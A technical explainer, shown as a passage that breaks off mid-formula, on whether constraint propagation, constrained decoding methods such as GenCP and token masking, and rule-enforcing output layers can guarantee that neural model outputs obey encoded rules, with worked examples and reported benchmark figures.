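# Can symbolic constraint propagation guarantee that a neural model's provisional outputs obey domain rules?

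## What constraint propagation does and what it proves

Constraint propagation is a technique for problems with strict rules, such as timetables, crosswords and Sudoku puzzles. A program keeps a list of possible values for each unknown and removes any value that a rule shows to be impossible. Removing one value often shows that another is impossible, so the program continues until it can remove no more. Computer scientists have studied the technique since the 1970s under many names, including "filtering" and "narrowing", and most constraint solvers rely on it.

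A neural network, by contrast, learns from examples and returns scores for possible outputs, such as words or digits. Nothing in its arithmetic forces the highest-scoring answer to obey a rule, even one that held in every training example. Engineers have therefore coupled networks to symbolic procedures, which are programs that apply explicitly written rules to discrete symbols, and use them to remove whatever breaks the rules. Many of these systems run in rounds. In each round, the network produces a provisional output, which is a complete or partial answer that it may still change. The procedure prunes that output, and the network continues from what remains. How much such a system can guarantee depends on what elimination proves by itself, and most answers to that question predate the neural systems.

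### Variables, domains and constraints

A *constraint satisfaction problem* has a set of variables, a *domain* of possible values for each variable, and constraints that specify which combinations of values are allowed. A solution gives every variable one value from its domain and satisfies all the constraints. In a Sudoku, the variables are the 81 cells, an empty cell starts with the digits 1 to 9 as its domain, and the constraints require different digits within each row, column and block. "Domain" has a different meaning in "domain rules", which are the rules of a field of application, such as a hospital's staffing rules or an airline's refund policy. Someone has to write those rules as constraints before anything below applies to them.

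*Constraint Propagation* (Bessiere, 2006) uses a crossword to show how propagation rules out values that cannot satisfy a constraint. If a six-letter slot calls for a European country and the second letter must be R, NORWAY and SWEDEN are ruled out. The same reasoning works on numbers. If two whole numbers between 1 and 10 must differ by more than 5, neither can be 5 or 6, because no number in the range is more than 5 away from 5 or 6.

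To delete values systematically, a program needs a test for each one. The course slides *Constraint Programming* (Lecoutre, 2021) base this test on a *support*, a combination of values that the constraint allows and that are all still in the current domains. A constraint is *arc-consistent* when every remaining value of each of its variables appears in at least one support. For a constraint between two variables, this means that every remaining value of either variable is compatible with at least one remaining value of the other.

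### AC-3, step by step

The best-known algorithm for reaching arc consistency is AC-3, which Alan Mackworth published in 1977. It keeps a list of checks to do, each pairing a variable with a constraint. For example, if X and Y both have the domain {1, 2, 3} and the only constraint is X < Y, the list starts with two checks, one for X and one for Y.

1. AC-3 checks X. The value 1 has a partner in Y = 2, and the value 2 has one in Y = 3. For X = 3 there would have to be a larger Y, and there is none, so AC-3 deletes it. X now has the domain {1, 2}.
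2. AC-3 checks Y. The value 1 would need a smaller X, which does not exist, so AC-3 deletes it. The values 2 and 3 both have a partner in X = 1. Y now has the domain {2, 3}.
3. Y has just lost a value, and any other constraint on Y would go back on the list, because some neighbour might have depended on the lost value. Here there is no other constraint. X needs no second look either, since the deleted Y = 1 had no partner in X and so supported nothing. The list is empty and AC-3 stops.

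Constraint propagation takes little computation. Checking one variable against one constraint means comparing up to $d$ values with up to $d$ partners, where $d$ is the size of the largest domain. A pair returns to the list only when a neighbouring domain shrinks, which can happen at most $d$ times. With $e$ two-variable constraints, AC-3 therefore takes on the order of $ed^3$ steps in the worst case. Its successors, beginning with AC-4 in 1986, record supports to avoid repeating searches, which reduces this to the order of $ed^2$. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, because it may have to check all $d^2$ combinations for every constraint. A Sudoku written as pairwise rules has 810 constraints and nine digits, so $ed^3$ is about 590,000 and $ed^2$ is about 66,000, both trivial for a computer.

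### Two gaps

Propagation reduces the possible combinations of X and Y from nine to four: (1,2), (1,3), (2,3) and (2,2), the last of which breaks the rule.

That leftover can lead a neural system to output an invalid assignment if it chooses each variable's value separately. Suppose the network scores 2 highest for both X and Y. Both values survive propagation, so the system outputs X = 2, Y = 2. Each value passed the arc-consistency test, but that test checks only whether each value has *some* compatible partner, and the partner of X = 2 is Y = 3.

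The solution is to make one choice at a time and propagate after each. If the program first fixes X at 2, AC-3 deletes Y = 2 and leaves Y = 3. If it first fixes Y at 2, AC-3 leaves X = 1. Both answers are legal, and the order of the choices determines which one the program reaches.

AC-3 can also fail to detect that a problem has no solution, even when nobody chooses any values. Suppose the morning, evening and night shifts must each have a different nurse, and the only nurses are Ana and Ben. The rule becomes three pairwise constraints, one for each pair of shifts. When AC-3 checks Ana on the morning shift, it finds a compatible value, Ben, for each of the other two shifts. The same holds for every other value, so AC-3 deletes nothing and stops with both nurses still in all three domains. Yet the problem has no solution, because two nurses cannot fill three shifts without repetition.

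A procedure that checks all three shifts together detects this immediately. Solvers have a special constraint for this, called *all-different*, with its own propagator (the code that deletes values for one constraint). Lecoutre explains that arc consistency for all-different is based on *Hall sets*. A Hall set is a group of variables whose combined domains contain exactly as many values as the group has variables. The group must use all of those values, so the propagator can delete them from every other variable's domain. The morning and evening shifts form a Hall set because their combined domains contain only two nurses, Ana and Ben. The propagator deletes both from the night shift's domain, which is then empty, and reports failure.

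Lecoutre illustrates this with a Sudoku block that has four open cells. Two can hold only 2 or 5, the third can hold 2, 5 or 7, and the fourth can hold 2, 5, 7 or 9. The two {2, 5} cells form a Hall set, so 2 and 5 can be removed from the other two. The third cell must then be 7, so the fourth must be 9. Pairwise constraints on the same four cells remove no values.

The gap depends much more on how much of the problem the propagator considers at once than on the problem's difficulty, since the nurse problem can be solved by simple counting. How the rules are written matters for the same reason. One of Bessiere's examples has four variables with values from 1 to 5. The constraints are that $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all different, that $x_1 \le x_2 \le x_3$, and that $x_4$ is at least twice $x_2$. In every solution, $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 2. If the constraints stay separate, full arc consistency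 still leaves both 1 and 2 in the domains of $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the first two are merged into the equivalent $x_1 < x_2 < x_3$, propagation fixes both variables.

Some propagators use weaker checks, usually for speed. *Bounds consistency* tests only the smallest and largest value of each domain. For the constraint $w + 3 = z$, with $w$ in {1, 3, 4, 5} and $z$ in {4, 5, 8}, Lecoutre shows that arc consistency cuts the domains to {1, 5} and {4, 8}, whereas bounds consistency changes nothing. Knowing that a system "uses constraint propagation" is therefore not enough to know which impossible values it will find.

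### What a deletion proves, and what a survivor does not

All these propagators have one property in common: they delete only values that occur in no solution. Bessiere puts it as a pair of inclusions. Write $D$ for the domains at the start, $D'$ for the domains after propagation, and $D_G$ for the ideal domains, which contain exactly those values that occur in some solution. Then

$$D_G \subseteq D' \subseteq D.$$

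Propagation narrows the domains in $D$ towards those in $D_G$, but never removes a value that $D_G$ contains. If some domain in $D'$ is empty, then $D_G$ is also empty, which proves that no solution exists.

Non-empty domains do not prove that a solution exists. The problem may have many solutions, one, or none. Apt notes in *The Essence of Constraint Propagation* that most notions of local consistency neither imply nor follow from the consistency of the whole problem. For example, the nurse problem above is arc-consistent but has no solution, while X < Y has three solutions but is not arc-consistent until AC-3 has run.

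*Global consistency* is the much stronger state in which every surviving value and partial assignment belongs to at least one full solution. A program can then pick values in any order, checking each against the constraints, and never has to backtrack (undo earlier choices and try others). Bessiere points out that solvers do not simply aim for this state because the rewritten problem is in general exponentially larger than the original. For a small, fixed set of rules, it can be worth doing the rewriting once, in advance, and some neural output layers compile their rules this way.

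Plain arc consistency is enough in two situations. One is a finished assignment, where every domain holds exactly one value. A constraint then has a support only if it allows that combination of values, so testing arc consistency amounts to checking each constraint. If the program tests every constraint, the assignment passes if and only if it is a solution.

The other is a problem whose constraints form a tree. This means that every constraint involves two variables, and that a drawing with a dot for each variable and a line between any two that share a constraint contains no loop. For such a problem, arc consistency with non-empty domains proves that a solution exists. The program can find one by giving any variable one of its remaining values and working outwards along the lines. Each new variable has a line to only one variable that already has a value, and arc consistency guarantees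 a compatible partner for that value. With X < Y < Z and the numbers 1 to 4, propagation leaves {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and choosing X = 2 leads to Y = 3 and Z = 4. The program must work in this order because values picked independently can still break a constraint, as X = 2 and Y = 2 did with X < Y, which is also a tree. The three nurse constraints form a triangle, so the guarantee does not cover them.

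Apt proved that propagators reach the same final domains in whatever order they run, provided that no propagator is postponed forever and two conditions hold. Each propagator may only remove values, and each must be *monotonic*, meaning that if it starts from smaller domains, it ends with domains that are smaller or the same. The final domains still contain all the original solutions, and if the domains are finite, the process stops.

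A collection of domains is stable if no propagator can delete anything more from it. Monotonic propagators that run until the domains are stable reach the same result in any order, and *The Rough Guide to Constraint Propagation* gives the core of the proof as a lemma. Let E be any stable collection inside the starting domains. If the current domains contain E, they still contain it after a propagator is applied, because a monotonic propagator's result on the current domains contains its result on E, which is E itself. The final domains therefore contain every such E. Two runs in different orders both end in stable collections, so each contains the other and they are equal.

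A neural network that takes part in propagation can violate either condition of Apt's theorem. "Keep only the favourite" removes values, but it is not monotonic. With 2 as the favourite, it reduces {2, 3} to {2} but leaves the smaller domain {3} unchanged, and {3} is not contained in {2}. This is why the order of choices mattered for X and Y. Fixing X first led to (2,3), fixing Y first led to (1,2), and fixing both before propagating led to failure. A network that restores a deleted value in the next round violates the other condition, and Apt's theorem then does not guarantee that the domains will stop changing.

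### How hard the exact answer is

Computing the ideal domains $D_G$ exactly, rather than approximating them by propagation, is at least as hard as deciding whether a constraint satisfaction problem has any solution, because checking whether the domains are empty would settle that question. Bessière and Cordier note in *Arc-Consistency and Arc-Consistency Again* that this decision problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method decides every such problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding one would prove that P equals NP, which remains an open question.

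Many texts go further and treat exponential time as a necessity. The usual support for this was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi put forward in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a constraint satisfaction problem in which every variable is either true or false and every constraint involves three variables. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published refutations. As Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm even counts the solutions, for constraints of any fixed width. Apart from a factor that is polynomial in the size of the problem, its running time is $2^{g(n)}$, and the exponent $g(n)$ is at most a constant multiple of

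$$n \cdot \frac{\log\log n}{(\log n)^{1/2}}.$$

A month later, according to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained 18-page proof, *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1, it is still 97% of $n$ at a million variables. This has had no practical consequences so far. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits into a computer's memory. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method considerably but still estimates that, on general 3-SAT, it becomes faster than the best older algorithms only at around $2^{8.6 \cdot 10^9}$ variables,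 a number with more than two billion digits.

The refutation affects some constraint problems but not others. A problem with a fixed number of values per variable and a fixed number of variables per constraint translates into SAT with only a constant-factor increase in variables, so the new bound applies to it too. Translating other problems, such as Fortnow's examples of Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem, enlarges them too much for the algorithm to give any improvement. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose that theorists fall back on a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ on inputs of length $L$, for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, and the October algorithms are consistent with it. Their paper, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, also shows that the hypothesis is equivalent to the same lower bound, in terms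 of the number of variables, for every NP-complete family of true-or-false constraint problems. If the hypothesis holds, the worst cases are still very nearly as hard as people had assumed, but it is unproven, as the refuted conjecture was.

This affects which checks are practical to run, but not the soundness of propagation, which doesn't depend on any hardness assumption. No known method can determine quickly, for every input, whether a partial assignment can still be completed, whereas arc consistency can always be enforced quickly. Good solvers combine propagation with search and settle many large practical problems quickly, but a designer who relies on one is assuming that the rules at hand are among those it can handle.

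### From network scores to domains

Constraint propagation works on sets of possible values, while a neural network produces scores. The two can easily run on the same hardware. Yang (2024), in *Paralleling and Accelerating Arc Consistency Enforcement with Recurrent Tensor Computations*, rewrote arc consistency as array operations of the kind that graphics processors perform for neural networks. On random problems with 1,000 variables and a constraint between every pair, AC-3 needed about 108,000 single checks after each assignment, while the array version finished in fewer than four parallel rounds on average. But the arrays hold only zeros and ones, which mark whether each value is in the domain, so somebody still has to decide which of the network's scores become ones.

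The obvious methods are to keep only each variable's highest-scoring value, its top $k$ values, or every value whose score reaches a threshold. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions from the same scores. In the earlier example, X < Y, a network might score the values 1, 2 and 3 at 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 for X, and at 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 for Y.

| Values kept | Domain of X | Domain of Y | After propagation |
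|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | {2} | {2} | empty |
| Top two | {2, 3} | {1, 2} | empty |
| Score of at least 0.10 | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | X = 2, Y = 3 |
| Everything | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | X in {1, 2}, Y in {2, 3} |

The first two rows end in an empty domain although the problem has three solutions. The empty domain proves only that no solution lies among the values kept, so a system that reports "the rules cannot be satisfied" on this basis is claiming something it has not established. The system can widen the selection and try again, but failure proves that the original problem has no solution only if the system has restored the full domains or has some other proof that the discarded values were impossible.

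The favourite-only recipe leaves one value per variable, so propagation has nothing to narrow down and serves as a *verifier*, a program that tests a finished output against the encoded rules. The verdict is exact, but it doesn't help find a better answer. Larger selections leave room for repair but bring back the gaps described above. In the third row, the domains happen to shrink to a single legal pair, but in the last row, (2,2) is again among the remaining combinations.

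Poor scores can make a system discard every solution. This risk grows under *distribution shift*, when the data in use differ from the training data and the correct value may receive a score near zero. However poor the scores are, an exact final check still rejects any illegal finished output, because it depends only on the values and the constraints.

### Three different promises

A guarantee from such a system may mean that a finished output obeys the encoded rules, that an unfinished output can still be completed without breaking those rules, or that the output is correct in the real world.

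It is easiest to guarantee that the finished output obeys the encoded rules. This requires a *sound check*, one that never passes an output that breaks those rules, and a system that withholds any output that fails it. The guarantee holds however bad the neural network is. Propagation isn't necessary, but it raises the chance that the system will have an output to release. The guarantee covers every answer the system gives, but people promoting it may leave out that the system might not give one.

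An unfinished output needs a different standard, which is whether it can be completed without breaking a rule. A partial roster with no violation so far is *extendable* if it can be completed legally and a *dead end* if it cannot. For example, suppose four shifts need four different nurses. Cleo or Dev can work the morning, and Ana, Ben or Dev can work any of the evening, night and standby shifts. If a network puts Dev on the morning, pairwise propagation removes Dev from the other three shifts and stops. Ana and Ben are still available for each of those shifts, so no domain is empty, but two nurses cannot fill three shifts. An all-different propagator would have prevented the mistake by ruling Dev out of the morning. The evening, night and standby shifts form a Hall set, meaning that they have only three possible nurses between them and need all three. Such a propagator is enough when there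 is a single all-different rule. In a Sudoku, where 27 such rules overlap, each propagator is exact for its own row, column or block, but a value can pass all of them without belonging to any solution.

To guarantee extendability for arbitrary rules, a system needs a *complete solver*, one that finds a solution whenever there is one and otherwise proves that there is none. Before each commitment, the solver must find at least one full completion, which means solving the NP-complete problem again at every step. Systems that show or act on partial results have the most reason to run this check. Text generators face a version of the same problem, in which the completion is the unwritten rest of the sentence. Systems that can backtrack may tolerate dead ends, as long as they discover them before anything irreversible happens.

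Whether the output is correct or safe in the world depends on facts outside the constraint satisfaction problem. The roster may satisfy every constraint and still assign a nurse who is on leave, because nobody encoded leave. The constraint "different nurses on all shifts" may poorly represent a regulation about hours of rest. Errors may also occur in *grounding*, the step that turns images, text or network scores into the symbols on which the rules operate. If the network reads a printed 7 as a 1, the solver may return a valid solution to the wrong puzzle. Propagation cannot detect a misreading that leaves the puzzle solvable, because it operates only on the symbols it receives. Evidence that the output is correct or safe must also come from measured error rates for the grounding step and from people who compare the encoded rules with the rules they were meant to express.

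## Generating text with a constraint solver: GenCP

Every cell of a Sudoku has a domain before the solver starts, but the words of a sentence do not, because a language model writes from left to right, one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the candidates for each word depend on the words before it. GenCP therefore builds the constraint satisfaction problem while it writes. *Combining Constraint Programming Reasoning with Large Language Model Predictions* (Régin, De Maria and Bonlarron, 2024) introduced the method for rules about form, such as exact lengths and required or forbidden words. Chatbots of the time were bad at counting, and five of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced a sentence of exactly 82 characters in only 2 of 50 attempts.

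### How GenCP builds a sentence

In GenCP, each word is a variable, and the language model supplies its domain.

1. GenCP adds a variable for the next word.
2. It sends the sentence so far to the language model and takes the model's most probable continuations as the domain. Later experiments asked for the top 50 tokens.
3. It adds the constraints that apply to the new word, and propagators delete the candidates that break them.
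4. If the domain is empty, GenCP backtracks to an earlier word and tries another candidate there. Otherwise it picks a candidate and, unless the sentence is finished, returns to step 1.

Régin and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that must not contain the letter "e". After "A", the model proposes "man", "house" and "boy", and the propagator deletes "house". GenCP tries "boy", but the propagator deletes every candidate for the third word, so GenCP backtracks and tries "man". The model then proposes "drinks", "and" and "helps". The propagator deletes "helps", and the search continues from "A man drinks" or "A man and".

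The usual alternative, beam search, keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial sentences at each step and permanently discards the rest. On the 82-character task, a beam search that kept 50 partial sentences ran for 1,123 seconds and returned one legal sentence and 109 illegal ones. GenCP found a legal sentence in 47 seconds, after 13 backtracks. It returned no illegal sentences on this task or the other three.

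### Ten characters and two words left

Suppose a sentence must have ten words, eight are in place, and the last two must total ten characters, not counting spaces and punctuation. The language model has filled the ninth word's domain with 50 candidates. If the tenth word's domain were also filled, a propagator could compare the lengths in both and delete every candidate that can't be paired with one in the other domain to make ten characters. But the model lists candidates for the tenth word only after GenCP has chosen the ninth. Until then, the propagator can only delete candidates for the ninth word that have more than nine characters.

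GenCP therefore must use trial and error. It might try "the", ask the model for the next word, find no seven-letter word in the list, and backtrack. In the worst case, this takes 50 further model calls and covers 2,500 pairs of words. *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation* (Bonlarron, De Maria and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain that left-to-right generation leaves propagation "starved" because the later domains do not exist yet.

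GenCP addresses this by using a second model, BERT, to look ahead. BERT is a *masked language model*, which learns to fill in blanks from the words on both sides. GenCP gives it the first eight words followed by two blanks, and BERT returns candidates for the second blank. If these have three, five or seven letters, the ninth word must have seven, five or three. The propagator deletes all other candidates for the ninth word before GenCP tries any. The main language model still sets the order in which GenCP tries the rest.

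BERT's preview saves time but can lose solutions, unlike ordinary propagation, which removes only values that occur in no solution. BERT predicts the tenth word without the ninth as input, and its list may differ from the one the main model would give later. If BERT proposes no six-letter word, the solver deletes every four-letter candidate for the ninth word, including any that the main model would have followed with a suitable six-letter word.

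### What the preview changed

Bonlarron and colleagues tested three versions of GenCP on tasks inspired by COLLIE, a benchmark for text generation under constraints. The original version treats every word as a single token, which in practice restricts it to short, common words. The second lets a word span several tokens, so "Using" can be built from "Us" and "ing". The third adds the preview. The main model was babbage-002, an OpenAI base model not trained to follow instructions.

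| Task | Version | Main model calls | Preview calls | Backtracks | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence of 82 characters | Original | 444 | 0 | 375 | 3 |
| | Multi-token words | 456 | 0 | 211 | 4 |
| | With preview | 359 | 32 | 170 | 10 |
| Two sentences of 60 characters and 10–15 words each | Multi-token words | 446 | 0 | 136 | 3 |
| | With preview | 341 | 40 | 193 | 6 |
| Two sentences of 72–74 characters and 14 words each | Multi-token words | 466 | 0 | 447 | 0 |
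| | With preview | 422 | 12 | 258 | 2 |

On the 82-character task, the original version needed 148 model calls per solution and the preview version needed 39, counting calls to both models. The benefit is clearest on the last task, where the search without a preview backtracked 447 times and found no solution.

The experiment covered only three tasks and two small models, with a single count for each result, so it doesn't show how much the numbers would vary between runs. The preview also covers only the last two words of each sentence. When the team extended it to three or four, GenCP found fewer solutions in the same time. GenCP solved three other tasks, which had looser rules, without a preview. For instance, it wrote 13 texts of three sentences, each with at least 15 words, and never backtracked. The preview seems to help mainly when the last words have to reach an exact total.

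### Legal text, incomplete search

Every text that GenCP returns satisfies the encoded constraints, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such text exists. Régin and colleagues write that GenCP can guarantee to find "every solution (if any)", but this holds only for sentences made of words that the language model listed. If the only legal continuation ranks 51st and GenCP retrieves only the top 50, backtracking won't find it. They acknowledge that longer lists may yield new solutions. With a preview, a failed search doesn't even rule out a legal sentence made of listed words.

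*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou et al., 2026) draws the same distinction for a system that generates programs. It proves that all the system's outputs obey the rule if the final check is sound, even when the check on unfinished text is faulty. Its result about finding solutions is relative to the model and the sampling method, such as choosing among the top $k$ tokens. If the check on unfinished text never rejects a prefix that could be completed legally, the system can still produce every legal output that the model could have produced with that method.

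Neither guarantee covers meaning. One of the 2024 tasks asked for ten words, with "soft", "beach" and "math" in fixed positions. GenCP returned "The following soft skills are required beach resort jobs math", which satisfies every constraint. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under the language model, was 189, compared with 5 to 13 for the sentences printed from the two tasks without required words. Only the model's choice of candidates favors meaningful text, and tight constraints can force the search to use candidates far down the model's list.

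### Token masking, which never backtracks

A more common technique is *token masking*. Before the model picks each token, a program sets the probability of every illegal token to zero and rescales the rest. The model then picks a token and never revises it.

This can work without backtracking because the check on unfinished text is exact for some kinds of rules. One kind is the context-free grammar, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets and the syntax of data formats like JSON. For these grammars, a program can allow exactly those tokens after which some legal completion exists, so every partial output can be completed. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that every masked output that reaches its end marker belongs to the grammar. An output may never reach that marker, however, so *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits its guarantee to what the decoder can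 emit and does not guarantee that generation will end or that a generated program is correct.

A length limit can make it impossible to complete a text that could otherwise be extended into a valid one. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, tested this with a model that translates sentences into formal representations of their meaning. A limit of 68 tokens was enough for about 90% of the reference answers, and with masking alone, 93.5% of the 1,132 outputs were valid. A limit of 78 tokens was enough for about 95% of the reference answers, and 96.8% of the outputs were valid. The others ran out of tokens before they were complete.

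Zhang's decoder always keeps a complete, verified ending in reserve. It accepts the model's preferred token only if a program can find and verify a new ending that starts with that token and fits the remaining length. Otherwise it tries the model's next choices in order, and takes the reserve's next token if no token ranked above it qualifies. All outputs were valid under both limits, and the decoder never retracted a token. When Zhang withheld three quarters of the new endings as a stress test, the decoder still finished all 1,132 outputs, while one without a reserve finished only 344.

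A system that already has one full completion therefore doesn't need to run a complete solver before every later choice. It may reject a good token because it failed to find an ending for that token, but the partial output can still be completed. Finding the first completion can still be hard when the rules are arbitrary.

For simpler rules, a program can work out the shortest legal ending for every situation in advance. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) uses these endings to block any token that would leave too few tokens to finish. On the data formats tested, this extra mask had no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens. The method can also report before generation starts that no valid output fits the token limit.

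Dead ends also occur when the check on unfinished text is too weak for the rules. In *Constrained Sequential Inference in Machine Learning Using Constraint Programming* (Manibod, Saikali and Pesant, 2025), a model wrote molecules as strings of 40 tokens that had to follow a chemical grammar and keep the molecular weight within a narrow range. All 40 positions had domains from the start, so propagation could act on the whole string. Yet using propagation only as a filter, without backtracking, raised the success rate from 7% to just 18%. A likely reason is that, as with the overlapping Sudoku rules, a token can be compatible with the grammar and with the weight limit separately but not with both together.

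The success rate reached 92% when the solver also estimated how often each token occurs in full solutions and combined this estimate with the model's probabilities. The solver alone, with backtracking, succeeded every time, but its molecules had a perplexity of 1,237, compared with 8 for the combined method, so they were very unlike the molecules the model was trained on.

### How masking distorts probabilities

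Even when masking reaches a legal ending, it can favour outputs with a low probability under the model. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose catalogue includes "soccer gloves" and "used soccer shoes" but not "soccer shoes". The model starts with "soccer" with probability 0.6 and "used" with probability 0.4. After "soccer", the most likely next word by far is "shoes", so "soccer gloves" has a total probability of only 0.06, compared with 0.324 for "used soccer shoes".

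Both first words are legal, so masking doesn't change their probabilities. But after "soccer", the only legal continuation is "gloves", so its probability rises to 1. The final probabilities are 0.6 for "soccer gloves" and 0.36 for "used soccer shoes". This reverses the order before masking, when the model assigned the shoes more than five times the probability of the gloves.

To avoid this, the decoder would have to take into account how likely each token is to lead to a legal ending. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, give the correct probability of the next token $w$ after a prefix $x$ as

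$$P(w \mid x, \text{legal}) = \frac{P(w \mid x)\,c(xw)}{\sum_{v} P(v \mid x)\,c(xv)}.$$

Here $c(xw)$ is the probability that the model produces a legal text when it continues freely from $xw$. Masking replaces $c$ with 1 if any legal ending exists and with 0 otherwise. In the shop example, $c$ is 0.1 after "soccer", and masking treats it as 1.

Ye and colleagues prove that for any probability $p$ that a model places on illegal outputs, there are cases where the distortion is at least of the order of $\ln(1/(1-p))$. The theorem does not show that every model and rule produces this much distortion, although they call the bias universal.

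One remedy is to let the model write freely and discard illegal outputs, but this can be very slow. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for a database program, only 2 of 500 obeyed the grammar. Ye and colleagues instead generate with the mask and accept each result with a probability equal to the share of probability that survived the masks, which is 0.1 for the gloves and 0.9 for the shoes. Multiplying their masked probabilities, 0.6 and 0.36, by these shares gives 0.06 and 0.324, which restores the original ratio.

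The method of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues starts from an output generated under the mask. In each round, it cuts the current output at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest under the mask, and keeps either the old or the new version according to a rule based on their probabilities. Every version obeys the grammar, and the distribution of outputs converges to the correct one over successive rounds.

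The distortion can affect whether an output is useful. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that constraints on a code model sometimes make its programs less likely to work correctly. Manibod and colleagues saw another effect in music when they required a different number of notes in each bar. The model delayed meeting the rule until the end of the bar, so 27% to 43% of bars ended with the start of a new note, compared with 4% in real melodies. Gradually reducing the model's influence as the melody progressed lowered the share to between 23% and 32%.

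Backtracking has a similar drawback. Bonlarron and colleagues warn that it can lead GenCP to generate improbable text, and suggest that GenCP also backtrack when the sentence's probability falls below a threshold.

### Learned scheduling of checks

Checking many constraints before every token takes time, so some researchers train a second network to decide which check to run next. *Adaptive Constraint Propagation* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) tested such a scheduler, MetaJuLS, with the language model Llama-2-7B on LogicBench, where the output must be a well-formed and consistent logical expression. MetaJuLS satisfied the constraints in 98.2% of cases and took 79 milliseconds per output, compared with 92.3% and 168 milliseconds for the baseline system.

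The paper doesn't account for the missing 1.8% or include an experiment that would isolate its cause. Checks that the scheduler skipped are a plausible explanation, but length limits or inexact checks could also produce such failures. Outlines, a masking tool without a learned scheduler, also fell short of 100%, at 97.1%.

Some evidence suggests that checks are being skipped. By Apt's theorem, monotonic propagators reach the same result in any order if they all run until nothing changes. If the baseline enforces the same constraints and differs only in the order of its checks, a gain of six percentage points suggests that some checks do not run before the model picks a token. In a separate breakdown of decoding errors, 1.5% of MetaJuLS outputs contained something forbidden, which an exact and fully applied mask would have blocked. Running every check before each token would show whether skipped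 checks cause these failures.

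## Output layers that enforce rules by construction

A language model writes a sentence word by word, so a program can check each word as it appears. Many other networks return all their outputs at once, such as a classifier that scores dozens of labels for one image or a route planner that scores every square of a map. Researchers have tried two ways to make these outputs obey rules. A *soft penalty* raises the network's error score during training whenever its outputs break a rule. A *hard layer* is a final step in the network that can produce only legal outputs.

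### What a penalty in training achieves

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. A soft penalty adds a term to the loss that increases when outputs break the rules. The penalty acts only through the weights, and nothing checks new outputs once training ends. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software package for hard layers, therefore concludes that penalties reduce violations but cannot rule them out.

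In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) measured the difference on three tasks: finding the shortest route between two points on a small grid, predicting how a person would rank four types of sushi, and finding the easiest route across a map from the computer game Warcraft II. They tested a penalty, the *semantic loss*, that grows as the network puts less probability on legal outputs. A variant adds a term that favours confident predictions. The table gives the share of outputs that obeyed the rules.

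| Task | Plain network | Semantic loss | Variant | Hard layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes on a 4×4 grid | 7.0% | 75.2% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Sushi rankings | 2.7% | 69.8% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Routes on 12×12 Warcraft maps | 56.9% | 61.2% | not tested | 100% |

The plain Warcraft network labelled 97.7% of the squares correctly, but only just over half of its routes were valid. A route is valid only if its squares connect, and the network labels each square separately. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with X < Y, when the most likely values of X and Y are chosen separately.

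### CCN+ and semantic probabilistic layers

*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) traces the idea of building rules into a network's structure back to KBANN, a 1989 method that mapped rules onto neurons, although later training could corrupt those rules. In 2021, two of the same researchers published CCN, a final layer that kept its rules intact whatever the network learned. CCN worked only with *stratified* rules, which roughly means that no label may depend on its own negation.

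*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction by allowing any rule in propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". One such rule, from the PiShield package, is that a traffic light must be exactly one of red, yellow or green. The layer moves each label's score into the range that the rules permit. Suppose a network scores "shark" at 0.8 and "fish" at 0.3, and the rule is that every shark is a fish. If the layer handles "shark" first, it raises "fish" to at least 0.8, so "fish" passes any threshold that "shark" passes.

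Such layers can improve a network's accuracy as well as make its outputs obey the rules. When Stoian and colleagues compared networks that predict gene functions, the average score for precision and recall rose from 0.225 to 0.241 when training included such a layer.

A *semantic probabilistic layer* works on complete outputs instead of single labels. For an input $x$, let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the complete output $y$, and let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if $y$ obeys the rules and 0 if it does not. The layer returns

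$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\,c(x,y')}.$$

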